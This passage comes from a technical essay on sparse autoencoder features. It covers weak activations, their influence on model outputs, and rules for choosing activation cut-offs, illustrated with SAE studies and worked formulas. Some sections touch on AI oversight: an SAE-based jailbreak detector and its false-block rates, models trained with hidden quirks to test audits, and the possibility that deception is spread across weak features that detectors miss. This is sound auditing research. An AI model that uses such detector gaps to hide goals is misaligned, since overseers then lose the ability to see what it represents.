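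The same examples could also mean that the label is too narrow. Templeton and colleagues describe a label that had to change, although their example does not concern weak activations in particular. One feature responded to a misspelled variable name in Python, which suggested the label "typo in Python". Further tests showed it also responded to similar mistakes in C and Scheme, to division by zero and to invalid inputs, but not to the same typo in English prose. "Errors in code" fits all these results. With the original label, a researcher would have counted the division by zero as a false activation.

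A broader label such as "landmarks" fits the bridge feature less well, because the feature's strongest activations are almost all on the Golden Gate Bridge. A general landmark feature should be able to activate just as strongly on the Eiffel Tower. A description such as "the Golden Gate Bridge and, more weakly, things like it" would fit better. Unlike the usual kind of label, it also predicts activation strength, so it would be wrong if landmarks more similar to the bridge did not produce stronger activations.

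**Weak responses to the concept itself.** A feature can also respond weakly when its concept is clearly present. One possible reason is that several features divide the concept between them. The Arabic feature was off for five examples of the prefix "al-", Arabic for "the", and another Arabic feature was on in exactly those places. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "absorption" for a similar pattern, in which a general feature is off where a more specific one is on.

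In these cases, the general feature turns off. If a specific feature took over only part of its role, the general feature might instead stay on with a low activation. This could explain some of the Arabic tokens in the barely active group. A researcher could check by looking at which other features are active on those tokens.

### When the test for the concept is wrong

The same one-layer model has a feature for DNA sequences, written as long strings of the letters A, C, G and T. Bricken and colleagues tested it much as they tested the Arabic feature. Their program scored how likely a string was to be a random sequence of the four letters. It always scored at least two tokens together, because a single token such as "CAT" also occurs in other text. All ten randomly chosen examples with an activation above 6 were DNA. At lower activations, the program often found no DNA, so the feature seemed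 to become less specific, like the others.

The researchers then read random examples at four activation levels, including zero. In all but two of the disagreements between the feature and the program, the feature was right. For example, the program rejected "TGG AGT" because of the space. It also rejected sequences with punctuation or missing letters. So most of the apparent false activations in this sample were errors by the program.

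Whether an activation is false can depend on how the concept is defined. Scientists often write 5'- before a DNA sequence to mark one end of the molecule, and the feature was active on part of this prefix in "5'-TCT". The prefix isn't DNA, but switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting the DNA letters that followed. The activation is false if the label means "this token is DNA", but correct if it means "the text is in a DNA sequence or about to start one".

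These errors were common among weak activations, and not by coincidence. The program defined DNA by its most typical form, so strings with spaces or gaps, which are less typical, may both produce weaker activations and fail the test more often. If they do both, measured specificity will fall as activations weaken, even if the concept is present at every level. A falling curve cannot distinguish this from interference.

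Other tests had different errors. Bricken and colleagues tested a base64 feature with a program that looked for random strings of letters, digits and two symbols. The program wrongly included hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature, so the base64 feature seemed to miss many examples. The correlation between the feature and the test was 0.38, compared with 0.8 for DNA. For Hebrew, the program rejected many spaces and punctuation marks because they are not Hebrew characters, even where the feature was strongly active. Errors in a test can reduce a feature's measured sensitivity, as with base64, or its measured specificity, as with Hebrew, where the errors also affected strong activations.

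The DNA result is a good reason to distrust automatic tests, but it doesn't show that weak activations are usually correct. DNA is unusually distinctive text, and nobody has reported a similar correction for the bridge feature. Aizi's reading also relies on a language model's judgment of whole passages, which a stray space is unlikely to change. To find out whether the bridge feature's scores contain similar errors, a researcher would have to read a random sample of the activations that Opus scored 0 and look for connections it missed.

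### Tests that can tell the explanations apart

Training the same kind of model again from a different random starting point can help separate the causes of weak activations. Weak activations caused by related concepts should mostly return in the second run, while those caused by accidental overlap or a tilted direction should not. This is because a text's script and its similarity to other scripts stay the same between runs, but the directions that happen to overlap should change.

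Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer model and a new SAE, and found another Arabic script feature. Its activations correlated at 0.91 with those of the first feature, but for activations between 0 and 1, the second feature was more specific to Arabic. This suggests that at least some of the first feature's errors at weak activations came from the particular model or SAE rather than from Arabic script itself.

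The correlation cannot show how well the weak activations matched, because large values affect it much more than small ones. Two features could agree on nearly all strongly active tokens, disagree on most of the weak ones and still have a correlation above 0.9. The language model and the SAE both changed between the runs, so the comparison cannot separate interference within the model from a tilt in the SAE. Training several SAEs on one model would help, because a weak response that appeared in only one SAE would suggest that the SAE caused it, while one that appeared in all of them would be more likely to come from the model or the text.

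Researchers can also compare whole distributions of activations, since two concepts can activate the same feature at very different strengths. If bridge texts usually produce values around 10 and Eiffel Tower texts produce values around 0.3, checking only whether the feature is on will not distinguish them, but comparing the distributions will separate them almost perfectly. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) make this kind of comparison in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*. They say it was missing from earlier claims that SAEs separate concepts better than ordinary neurons do.

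This can show whether strength carries information about the concept, but not why. Interference, related concepts and graded confidence could all produce an activation near 10 for the bridge and near 0.3 for the Eiffel Tower. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to choose texts that test them, for instance by comparing landmarks that resemble the bridge with unrelated text that produces equally long vectors.

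Quirke and colleagues (2025) tested binary SAEs, in which an activation can only be 0 or 1, so a feature cannot mean one thing at 10 and another at 0.3. If weak activations are the main reason that features are hard to interpret, binary features should be much easier.

The binary SAEs had higher interpretability scores, but the advantage disappeared when Quirke and colleagues adjusted the scores for how often the features were active. An ordinary average over features gives the same weight to a feature that is on for one token in a million as to one that is on for one token in ten. A few very common, poorly understood features can therefore have little effect on the average while accounting for many of the activations that a researcher sees.

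The result counts against the idea that removing weak activations would make features clean. It does not show that activation strength is harmless, because a binary SAE has to learn new features under a severe constraint. A binary SAE may turn a feature fully on for inputs that would have produced a weak activation in an ordinary SAE, giving the Eiffel Tower the same value as the bridge. Applying a cut-off to a trained SAE's activations is different because it leaves the features unchanged and affects only which activations count.

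## Whether weak activations can be ignored

Researchers who interpret a feature from its strong activations often justify leaving out the weak ones with an argument like this:

1. Weak activations add little to the reconstructed vector.
2. They change the model's output very little.
3. So an interpretation that fits only the strong activations covers what matters.

Templeton and colleagues expect very weak activations to mean little, so the low specificity in that range does not worry them much. They have observed that setting activations below a threshold to zero can improve specificity without adding much reconstruction error, and they say that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. JumpReLU SAEs learn a similar threshold during training. But Templeton and colleagues mention the zeroing only in passing and give no figures for it, so the case for ignoring weak activations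 needs other evidence.

*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) gives a different reason to discount weak activations. Larger activations tend to come from inputs with a higher cosine similarity to the encoder direction, so a small one probably means that the feature has not detected anything. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but a long input vector can produce a larger activation than a short one that matches the encoder direction better.

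### What weak activations add to the reconstruction

Removing a weak activation hardly affects the reconstruction in the simplest case, where the SAE reconstructs a vector perfectly from decoder directions that have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Removing an activation of size f then raises the squared error by f², so removing an activation of 0.1 adds 0.01 and removing one of 10 adds 100.

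Shrinkage makes weak activations more important than this. In the earlier one-feature example, a sparsity penalty of weight λ reduced the activation for a property of strength s to s − λ/2. With λ = 1, a property of strength 0.6 gets an activation of 0.1. The squared error is 0.25 with the feature on and 0.36 with it off, so removing the activation adds 0.11 to the error, which is 11 times the square of the activation. In general, removing an activation f increases the squared error by f² + λf, and the λf term dominates when f is small.

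Overlap between features can matter even more. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) looked at vectors that an SAE reconstructed well and found about 21 active features in each, on average. The strongest feature supplied about 49% of the total activation and the second about 10%. The other 19 therefore shared about 41%, or roughly 2% each. If n features have the same activation f and each pair of decoder directions has a cosine of c, the squared length of their combined contribution is

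nf² + n(n − 1)cf²

If c = 0, the 19 weak features together contribute a vector about a fifth as long as the strongest feature's. But the active features had an average cosine of about 0.29 with one another, and with c at that value, the weak features' combined contribution is almost half as long as the strongest feature's.

How much weak activations help also depends on the SAE's design. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reconstructed vectors from CLIP, a model that relates images to text, by adding activations from largest to smallest. With TopK SAEs trained to keep 32 or 64 activations, the reconstruction stopped improving soon after reaching that number, whereas with ReLU SAEs it kept improving. In a similar test, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) found that the error of ReLU SAEs fell steadily and then levelled off. So some of the weakest activations may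 be unnecessary, but many weak activations can still improve a ReLU SAE's reconstruction.

### Removing the weakest activations after training

An early experiment on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, tested the rounding idea directly. The experimenter took an SAE trained on the residual stream at layer 3, set its weakest activations to zero, and passed the resulting reconstruction to the rest of the model. There were three approaches to choosing which activations to remove:

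- **By token:** remove the k smallest activations on each token.
- **By feature:** remove activations below a given percentage of the feature's maximum, or below a given percentile of its activations.
- **By a global threshold:** remove every activation below one value, such as 0.1, whichever feature it belongs to.

The global threshold worked best, even though features have different scales. This makes sense for reconstruction. If all decoder directions have the same length, an activation of 0.1 adds a vector of the same length whichever feature it comes from, so a global threshold removes the shortest contributions first. The result does not mean that a global threshold is best for deciding whether a concept is present.

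The experimenter measured the damage with cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Lower is better, and the original model's value on this text was 4.02. Halving the number of active features per token raised cross-entropy by about 0.08 compared with the full SAE reconstruction. This means the typical probability given to the correct token fell by about 8%.

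Removing the weak activations made both the reconstruction and the model's predictions worse, so these activations seem to include something the model uses. If they only helped the SAE copy noise, removing them should have made the reconstruction worse without affecting the predictions.

However, the experiment has no control for the size of the change. Replacing the model's vectors with slightly different ones could harm its predictions even if the missing part carried no information about any concept. The experiment also used only one small model, so the figure of 0.08 is a poor guide to how much the same cut would harm predictions in a model like Claude 3 Sonnet. The result is evidence that removing half of the active features can do little harm, but it doesn't show that the removal is harmless.

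### How activation size relates to influence

In a one-layer model, there is a good argument that strong activations have more influence than weak ones. Bricken and colleagues point out that features have an approximately linear effect on the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities for the next token. Suppose that each unit of a feature's activation adds 0.5 to a token's logit. An activation of 10 then adds 5, which multiplies the odds of that token by about 148, while an activation of 0.3 adds 0.15 and multiplies them by about 1.16.

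They also switched off the Arabic feature on two sets of passages, one with about half the activation of the other. The feature helped the model predict Arabic text in both sets, and the effects were larger where the activation was higher. But even the weaker activations they tested were far from the bottom of the feature's range.

Bricken and colleagues warn that the argument is only heuristic for deeper models, because later layers can transform a feature's contribution nonlinearly. Continuity guarantees that an activation close enough to zero has almost no effect, but we can't determine from continuity alone whether 0.3 is close enough.

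Later layers may suppress small changes. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* found that the same kind of random disturbance changed the model's output less when added to a vector from real text than when added to a randomly generated one. If later layers also suppress the changes that weak activations describe, the effects of those changes could be even smaller than a linear calculation suggests. But the disturbances were in random directions, and the model may be more sensitive to the directions that its features use.

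The size of an activation can also be a poor guide to its influence. *Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates this influence by multiplying the activation by the slope of the model's output with respect to it. An activation of 0.5 with a slope of 4 has an estimated effect of 2, while an activation of 10 with a slope of 0.1 has an estimated effect of only 1.

They tested this on reading-comprehension questions that Gemma 2 9B Instruct could already answer. After removing a group of features, they used an F1 score to compare the words of the model's new answer with those of the correct one. The score was 100 before the removal.

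| Features removed | F1 when ranked by activation | F1 when ranked by estimated influence |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 97.0 | 82.7 |
| Top 10 | 94.5 | 60.5 |
| Top group | 58.5 | 43.3 |
| Bottom group | 99.8 | 99.7 |

The top and bottom groups each contain half as many features as are active on the last token. The last row is weaker evidence that weak activations can be ignored than it first appears, because Shu and colleagues selected features from all those active anywhere in the input, which could be many more than are active on one token. They also averaged each feature's activation over the whole input, so a feature with an activation of 10 on just one token out of 200 would score only 0.05. The bottom group therefore consists of features that were barely present in the passage, and removing it is much less drastic than removing the weaker half of the activations on every token.

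*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) also considers more than activation size. It finds the features that contribute most to a linear probe's score by combining each feature's activation with how closely its decoder direction aligns with the probe's direction. A feature with a large activation contributes nothing to that score if its decoder direction is at right angles to the probe's.

Removing strongly active features doesn't always change what a model does, either. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied sentences in which GPT-2 Small has to predict which of two people receives an object. Some features activated 30 to 50 units more strongly on one name than on others. When Munigety removed 15 of these features at once, the model still chose the right name on 98% of prompts. The features that distinguished names most sharply also tended to have less causal effect. These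 results cover one small model on one task, but they are a counterexample to the idea that large activations reliably indicate large influence.

Redundancy may explain results like this. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, removed features that respond to a single word. This usually lowered the model's score for the word, but in one family of SAEs the word returned to within twice its original rank 96% to 98% of the time. If several features support the same prediction, removing any one of them can have little effect even though the model uses what they represent. Testing weak activations one at a time could likewise miss their combined effect.

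### Weighting activations by their size

If influence is roughly proportional to activation, a feature's many weak activations may matter less than its few strong ones. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020), a study of a neuron that responds to curves in the image classifier InceptionV1, introduced the expected value plot, which shows this. The neuron was active in only 11% of cases, and most of those activations were weak, so the strong ones are almost invisible in a plot of how common each activation is.

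Cammarata and colleagues instead plotted

f × p(f)

where p(f) is how common an activation of size f is. Adding this up over all values of f gives the neuron's average activation, so the plot shows how much each part of the range contributes to the average. They combined it with hand-made labels for over 800 images, which one of them had sorted without seeing the activations. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. They attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that cause the neuron to misfire.

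This neuron's positive activations followed an exponential distribution, in which each further step up the range is rarer by the same factor. For such a distribution, it is easy to calculate what a cut-off removes:

| Cut-off, as a multiple of the mean positive activation | Activations removed | Share of total activation removed | Share of summed squares removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
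| 0.5 | 39% | 9% | 1.4% |
| 0.69 | 50% | 15% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 63% | 26% | 8% |

In the simplest case above, the summed squares correspond to the increase in reconstruction error. Dropping the weaker half of the activations would remove only about 3% of the summed squares and 15% of the total activation. SAE features may not follow this distribution, but the table shows why a cut-off can halve the number of active features while losing far less than half of what they contribute to the reconstruction.

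The plot cannot show that weak activations have little influence, because it is based on the assumption that influence is proportional to size. Cammarata and colleagues offer the plot as an approximation, and note that strong activations could matter even more than it suggests, since some layers of an image model pass on only the largest value in each region. Other computations could do the opposite, for instance by responding to a weak activation and then levelling off as it gets stronger.

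### How small contributions add up

A more serious objection is that many weak activations could together carry information used by a circuit, which is a group of connected components in a model that carries out some task. If a component in a later layer reads the direction r, feature i contributes fᵢ(r · dᵢ) to its input. The component receives the sum of these contributions, which can be large even if each one is small.

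Suppose that 100 features each have an activation of 0.1 and that each unit of activation changes some output by 1, up or down. The total depends on how well their signs agree:

- If all 100 push the same way, the total is 10, as much as a single activation of 10 would contribute.
- If 60 push one way and 40 the other, the total is 2.
- If the signs are random, the total is typically about 1, because random contributions grow with the square root of their number.

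Weak activations caused by accidental overlaps might behave much like the random case, but those caused by related concepts could reinforce each other more often. For example, a passage about a suspension bridge in a foggy bay might weakly activate features for several landmarks, and each could slightly shift the input of a component that reads "famous structure" in the same direction. The positive average cosine between active features in GPT-2 suggests that this is possible, although a circuit doesn't necessarily read what overlapping decoder directions have in common.

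The usual reply is that strong activations still dominate. The Pythia-70M experiment supports this on average, since removing half of the active features did only modest damage. But some circuits might still depend on weak activations in situations too rare in ordinary text to affect that average much. This matters to a safety auditor because a model could in principle represent something like deception through a combination of weakly active features, none of them labeled "deception".

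### When one direction dominates the measurements

Reconstruction and ablation (switching features off to see what changes) results can be misleading when a few very large values dominate a model's vectors. Delisle and Tan found that their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance by the usual measure. Most of that variance lay along a single direction, which the SAEs reconstructed almost perfectly. Outside that direction, they left 33% of the variance unexplained.

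The two figures are compatible because of a simple relationship. If the dominant direction has a share w₁ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost exactly, then

unexplained share outside the direction ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w₁)

This can make weak activations look unimportant. Suppose that one direction has 97% of the variance, as in GPT-2, and that weak activations account for a fifth of the remaining 3%. Removing them would raise the unexplained share by only 0.6 percentage points, even though it would remove a fifth of the variance outside the dominant direction. When a cut-off adds little reconstruction error, it is therefore worth checking the error outside that direction as well.

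The dominant direction also distorts measures of a feature's importance. Suppose the first coordinate is the dominant direction and two features contribute (6, 8) and (6, −8). Together they give (12, 0), because the second coordinates cancel. Removing the second feature leaves (6, 8), which halves the first coordinate and adds an error of 8 in the second. Both features have an activation of 10 and seem important, but part of the error from removing either one comes from breaking the cancellation.

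Delisle and Tan found evidence of this in real SAEs. In GPT-2, removing a single feature could raise perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy, by 17%. Yet about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in an SAE trained from a different random starting point, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Removing only the part of each important feature's contribution outside the dominant direction reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage in four models. When they excluded features that overlap with the dominant direction from the ranking, the average effect of GPT-2's top 50 fell from 0.097 to 0.013.

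They ablated whole features rather than comparing weak and strong activations, so their results bear on the argument only indirectly. The results do show that a large effect from removing a feature is not always evidence that its activation carries a meaningful signal. The problem did not appear in ReLU SAEs with a penalty on activation size, the type that Templeton and colleagues used, where 95% to 100% of the top 50 features recurred. Training an SAE on vectors without the dominant direction, then adding it back, also made the important features much more reproducible.

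### Whether the strong activations cover what matters

An interpretation may need to account for weak activations even if they have little effect on average. An average increase of 0.08 in cross-entropy could mean an increase of 0.08 on every token, or of 8 on one token in a hundred and none on the rest. Someone who wants a rough description of what a feature contributes could accept either, but only the first would be acceptable for predicting what the model will do in an unusual case.

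Leaving out weak activations also makes a label less useful for predicting the effects of interventions. Suppose a feature responds strongly to errors in code and weakly to many other things, and the model uses the weak responses in unrelated computations. Switching off the feature everywhere would affect those computations too, but a researcher couldn't predict this from the label "errors in code". The label would also fail to explain the feature's role in a circuit on every input where the feature is weakly active.

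The Pythia-70M experiment lacks a control that would help settle how much weak activations matter. On each token, a researcher could remove the weak activations' combined contribution, separately subtract a random vector of the same length, and compare the resulting increases in loss. If the weak activations were only noise, removing them should raise the loss no more than subtracting the random vector. If removing them raised the loss much more on a small number of tokens, researchers could examine those tokens for circuits that depend on weak activations.

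## Rules for deciding that a feature is active

Anyone who uses a feature as a detector has to decide which activations count. An SAE has a built-in threshold, but training tunes it for reconstruction, so researchers often apply their own cut-off afterwards. In this table, f is the feature's activation on a token.

| Rule | The feature is active when | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| Above zero | f > 0 | nothing |
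| Fixed value | f > c, with the same c for every feature | a choice of c |
| Fraction of the maximum | f > c × the feature's largest activation | a sample of text |
| Quantile | f > the value that a share q of the feature's activations stay below | a sample of text |
| Mean plus standard deviations | f > m + zs, where m is the feature's mean activation and s its standard deviation | a sample of text |
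| Fitted cut-off | f > the value that best separates labelled examples | text with and without the concept |
| Noise floor | f > the value that only a small share α of irrelevant tokens exceed | text without the concept |

A fixed nonzero cut-off is the only rule whose result depends on the scale of a feature's activations. The other cut-offs either scale with the activations or stay at zero.

### Rules that need only the activations

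One rule counts a feature as active whenever its activation is above zero. This matches the decoder, which uses every nonzero activation, but it also counts activations caused by interference when the feature's concept is absent. The rule also fails for methods that rarely produce exact zeros, such as the sparse coding search that left all 16,896 features slightly active.

A tiny fixed threshold keeps near-zero activations from counting. In *The Deepfake Detective*, Sahoo and Junkin (2025) trained SAEs on a model that classifies face images as real or fake. They count a feature as active if its largest activation over the dataset exceeds a small tolerance. A larger fixed threshold also removes some interference, but it is much stricter for a feature that peaks at 1.5 than for one that peaks at 10.

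Setting the cut-off at a fraction of each feature's maximum corrects for this, but the maximum is unstable because it depends on a single token and grows with the size of the sample. Suppose a feature's positive activations follow an exponential distribution with mean m, as the curve-detecting neuron's did. The largest of 1,000 positive activations is then about 7.5m on average, and the largest of a million is about 14.4m. A cut-off at 10% of the maximum would remove 53% of the positive activations in the smaller sample and 76% in the larger one. One extremely long token vector can also raise the maximum. If it gave the bridge feature an activation of 100, the 10% cut-off would be 10, and many ordinary sentences about the bridge would no longer count.

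In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) use a different maximum, the strongest activation on the same input across all layers. To find the features involved in recalling a fact, they keep those whose activation exceeds a fraction of this maximum. Whether a feature counts therefore depends on the activations of other features, much as in a TopK SAE. With a fraction of 0.1, an activation of 0.3 counts if the strongest feature is at 2 but not if it is at 10. Activations in different layers may also be on different scales, in which case a layer with large activations can set the threshold too high for features in other layers.

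A quantile is less sensitive to a single extreme value, but the analyst has to decide whether to include zeros. If zeros are included, the 99th percentile is zero for any feature that is active on less than 1% of tokens, so the rule is the same as "above zero". Most features in a large SAE are far rarer than that. If zeros are excluded, the rule keeps a fixed share of the positive activations regardless of how many are correct. For example, 81% of the Arabic feature's activations were correct, so keeping only the top tenth would discard at least 71 of every 81 correct ones.

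A common rule counts a value as unusual if it is more than z standard deviations above the mean. In a normal distribution, about 0.1% of values are more than three standard deviations above the mean. SAE activations are mostly zeros with a long tail, so the rule behaves very differently on them. The next table applies the rule with z = 3 to features whose positive activations follow an exponential distribution with mean m. The rule's mean and standard deviation are calculated over all tokens, including those with zero activation.

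| Share of tokens on which the feature is on | Cut-off | Positive activations removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.41m | 76% |
| 1% | 0.43m | 35% |
| 0.1% | 0.14m | 13% |
| 0.001% | 0.013m | 1.3% |

For a rare feature, the zeros pull both the mean and the standard deviation towards zero, so the rule removes almost nothing. This is a serious weakness because false activations reduce specificity most when the concept is rare.

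Aswal and Hudelot (2025) compared these statistical rules directly in their work on ConceptGuard (also titled *LLMSymGuard*), the jailbreak detector mentioned in the first section. They trained an SAE on the first layer of a small Llama model and picked out 134 features that respond to meaningful content in harmful prompts. For each feature, they tried three kinds of cut-off: a percentile (such as the 90th, 95th or 99th), the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, and the largest activation in the training data. They combined each kind with five rules for blocking a prompt and compared the share of harmful prompts blocked with the share of safe prompts blocked.

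A cut-off of the mean plus 2.5 to 3.5 standard deviations worked best for four of the five blocking rules. The fifth used the 95th percentile, but it required all 134 features to exceed their cut-offs somewhere in the prompt and blocked nothing, so its result is not evidence for a percentile cut-off.

This only weakly supports the rule in general. Aswal and Hudelot report only the winning combination for each blocking rule, so we don't know by how much the mean-based cut-off won. They had also discarded features with a mean activation of 0.005 or less, which removed the rare features for which the rule works worst. And they calculated the means and standard deviations from 1,500 harmful prompts, so an activation above the cut-off is unusual for harmful text but not necessarily for ordinary text.

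### The cut-off that makes the fewest errors

None of these rules takes account of how common the concept is. To see why that matters, suppose that the encoder's dot product is normally distributed with mean 0 when the concept is absent and mean μ when it is present, with the same variance σ² in both cases. The concept is present on a share p of tokens. The cut-off that makes the fewest errors follows in three steps:

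1. Near any value t, the number of tokens with the concept is proportional to p × exp(−(t − μ)²/2σ²), and the number without it is proportional to (1 − p) × exp(−t²/2σ²).
2. To make the fewest errors, count the feature as active wherever the first number is larger.
3. The cut-off is where the two are equal. Taking logarithms and solving for t gives

t = μ/2 + (σ²/μ) ln((1 − p)/p)

If half of all tokens have the concept, the logarithm is zero and the cut-off lies midway between the two means. The cut-off rises as the concept gets rarer, because there are more tokens without the concept that can produce false activations. More noise strengthens this effect.

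With μ = 1 and σ² = 0.065 (the variance of the interference from 50 properties in 768 dimensions), the formula gives a cut-off of about 0.69 for a concept present on 5% of tokens and 0.95 for one present on 0.1%.

| Concept present on | Cut-off | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of tokens | 0.5 | 97.5% | 67% |
| 5% of tokens | 0.69 | 89% | 93% |
| 0.1% of tokens | 0.5 | 97.5% | 4% |
| 0.1% of tokens | 0.95 | 58% | 85% |

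A cut-off of 0.5 is best for a balanced dataset, in which half the tokens have the concept. Researchers often test detectors on such datasets. If they apply the same cut-off to ordinary text in which one token in a thousand has the concept, recall stays the same, but about 96% of the activations above the cut-off are false positives.

The formula treats a missed concept and a false alarm as equally bad. If missing a concept is R times as bad, the logarithm becomes ln((1 − p)/(Rp)). An auditor who considers a missed case of deception 100 times as bad as a false alarm would lower the cut-off for the rarer concept from 0.95 to 0.65. That raises recall to 92% and lowers precision to 15%, so the auditor would examine about seven tokens for every real case found.

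These cut-offs apply to the dot product before the encoder adds its bias. With a bias of −0.5, a dot product of 0.95 gives an activation of 0.45. An analyst can only make the encoder's cut-off stricter, because the ReLU has already set the activation to zero for any dot product below 0.5.

The rule is hard to apply in practice, mainly because nobody knows p, μ or σ² for most features. It also assumes that the noise is normal, which matters most for rare concepts. Their cut-off is 3.7 standard deviations above the noise mean, and only about one in 10,000 tokens without the concept exceeds it. If ten times as many did, precision at a cut-off of 0.95 would be 37%, not 85%. Co-occurring properties could easily have that effect, so the exact figures are only illustrative, but the conclusion that rarer concepts need stricter cut-offs doesn't depend on them.

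### Cut-offs fitted to labelled data

An analyst who has labelled examples can try several cut-offs instead of relying on the assumptions. Board games suit this because a program can work out the exact position from the moves. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained SAEs on small language models that had learned chess and Othello from lists of moves. For chess, the properties they looked for included the presence of each of the twelve kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares.

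One rule counts a feature as active when its activation exceeds a fraction t of its maximum. This rule was tested with values of t from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. For each property, the feature that detects it best has the highest F1 score, and the average of these scores across properties is called coverage. The best value of t was typically 0, 0.1 or 0.2.

A low cut-off often works well here, but this may not hold for rare concepts in language. Many pieces stay on the same square for much of a game, so some of these properties are common, and the formula gives common properties a low cut-off. The grid is also coarse. For a feature that peaks at 10, it has no cut-off between 0 and 1, where most of the interference would be.

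A second metric, board reconstruction, uses features whose precision for a property is at least 0.95 on 1,000 training games. On another 1,000 games, the property counts as present if any of its chosen features is active. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, the best chess SAEs reach a coverage of 0.48 and a board reconstruction score of 0.85. The difference makes sense if several features each detect a piece in some positions, because together they can detect it even though none has high recall.

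As written, the formula for board reconstruction picks the best cut-off t separately for each test position, which requires already knowing the position. The scores are therefore best read as what the features could achieve with a well-chosen cut-off.

A fitted cut-off can also score well for the wrong reason. The review notes that when the score included pieces on their starting squares, board reconstruction reached 0.52 in the chess model's first layer, where linear probes find little information about the board. Probes on an untrained model scored 0.89 at detecting castling rights, because these rights depend partly on how far the game has gone and on patterns in the transcript. An analyst can use labels to choose a good cut-off for predicting a concept, but this can't establish that the model represents the concept.

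Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, applied a similar rule to a model of proteins, in which each token is an amino acid. They rescaled every feature so that its largest activation over 50,000 proteins was 1, then tried cut-offs of 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. For each pair of a feature and a biological concept, they kept the cut-off with the highest F1. They chose features on half of the proteins and reported results on the other half. This split matters because, with thousands of features and five cut-offs to choose from, the best combination will score well partly by luck.

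This method can give the same feature different cut-offs for different concepts, so it doesn't set a single threshold for when the feature is active. The method also depends on complete labels. One feature was strongly active on a protein that the database did not label as containing a Nudix box motif, though another database did. If many labels are missing, correct activations count as false positives, and the fitted cut-off may be too high.

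The cut-off that maximises F1 is generally lower than the one that minimises errors. In terms of the table at the start, F1 = 2A/((A + B) + (A + C)). If a borderline token has probability r of containing the concept, counting it as active adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2r to the numerator. This raises F1 only if r is greater than F1/2. F1 is therefore highest at the cut-off where r equals F1/2, which is at most one half, while errors are fewest where r is exactly one half. For the concept on 0.1% of tokens, F1 is highest at a cut-off of about 0.91, slightly below the 0.95 that minimises errors.

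### Noise floors

If labelled examples of the concept are scarce, an analyst can still measure how strongly noise alone activates the feature by running it on text that certainly lacks the concept. The analyst can then set the threshold at, say, the value that one token in 10,000 of this text exceeds. This sets the false positive rate directly, without assuming how the noise is distributed.

This method requires plenty of text. In 100,000 irrelevant tokens, about ten would exceed such a cut-off, and a count of ten is typically off by about three. The text must also resemble the text the detector will be used on. A noise floor for the bridge feature measured on recipes would be too low for travel writing, where other monuments produce weak activations. A noise floor also doesn't measure how strongly the concept itself activates the feature, so a cut-off based on it may exclude most real cases.

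Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used a noise floor at a later stage of the analysis. They trained small language models to have a hidden quirk, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts, and tested whether interpretability methods could reveal it. The SAE test used public SAEs for Gemma 3 1B and 50 prompts unrelated to either quirk. They selected up to 150 features whose activations had risen most compared with the original model, and had a language model judge whether each feature's label was relevant to the quirk.

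Some labels will seem relevant by chance. To measure how often, Szablewski and colleagues applied the judge for one quirk to models trained to have the other, which gave seven control scores for each noise floor. They fitted a t-distribution, which resembles a normal distribution with heavier tails, to these scores and used its 95th percentile as the floor. This floor applies to the share of relevant labels, not to the activations.

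Only one of the twelve quirky models exceeded its floor, scoring 0.062 against a floor of 0.057. This is hardly evidence of a signal, because if each model had an independent 5% chance of exceeding its floor through noise alone, at least one of the twelve would do so 46% of the time. Szablewski and colleagues concluded that the SAEs left little valid signal and excluded them from their main results.

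The floors are rough because the 95th percentile of seven scores has to be extrapolated. Some of the fitted floors were above every control score, while others were below several. When the researchers ranked features by activation alone, some models did exceed the floor on prompts about food or the military. The original Gemma model, which had no quirk, also exceeded it, so a score above the floor showed that something relevant was active but not that the quirk was the cause.

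### Taking the maximum over a long text

Researchers often want a verdict on a whole passage, so they take a feature's maximum over all the tokens and compare that with the cut-off. This is called max-pooling, and it multiplies the opportunities for error. If each irrelevant token has a probability q of exceeding the cut-off, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of n tokens does is

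1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

In the normal example, a cut-off of 0.5 gives q = 2.5%, so at least one token in a passage of 100 irrelevant tokens would exceed the cut-off 92% of the time. With the stricter cut-off of 0.95, q is about 0.01%, and the probability that at least one token exceeds it is around 9% for 1,000 tokens and over 60% for 10,000.

Neighbouring tokens have similar vectors, so the real probabilities would be lower than these. Pooling over several features raises them again, since each feature is another chance to exceed a cut-off. For example, Aswal and Hudelot's strictest rule blocks a prompt if any of the 134 features exceeds its cut-off on any token. It blocked 92.8% of harmful prompts but also 91.2% of safe ones. If the features were independent, each would need only a 1.8% chance of exceeding its cut-off somewhere in a safe prompt for the rule to block that many safe prompts.

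One remedy is to require more than one activation. When Aswal and Hudelot required at least eight features to exceed their cut-offs on the same token, the system blocked 78.8% of harmful prompts and 21.6% of safe ones. Half the test prompts were harmful, so most of the blocked prompts were too. If only one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, the same rates would mean that about one in 275 blocked prompts was harmful.

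Another remedy is to raise the cut-off for longer texts. To keep the chance of a false positive at 5% in the normal example, the cut-off must rise with length as follows.

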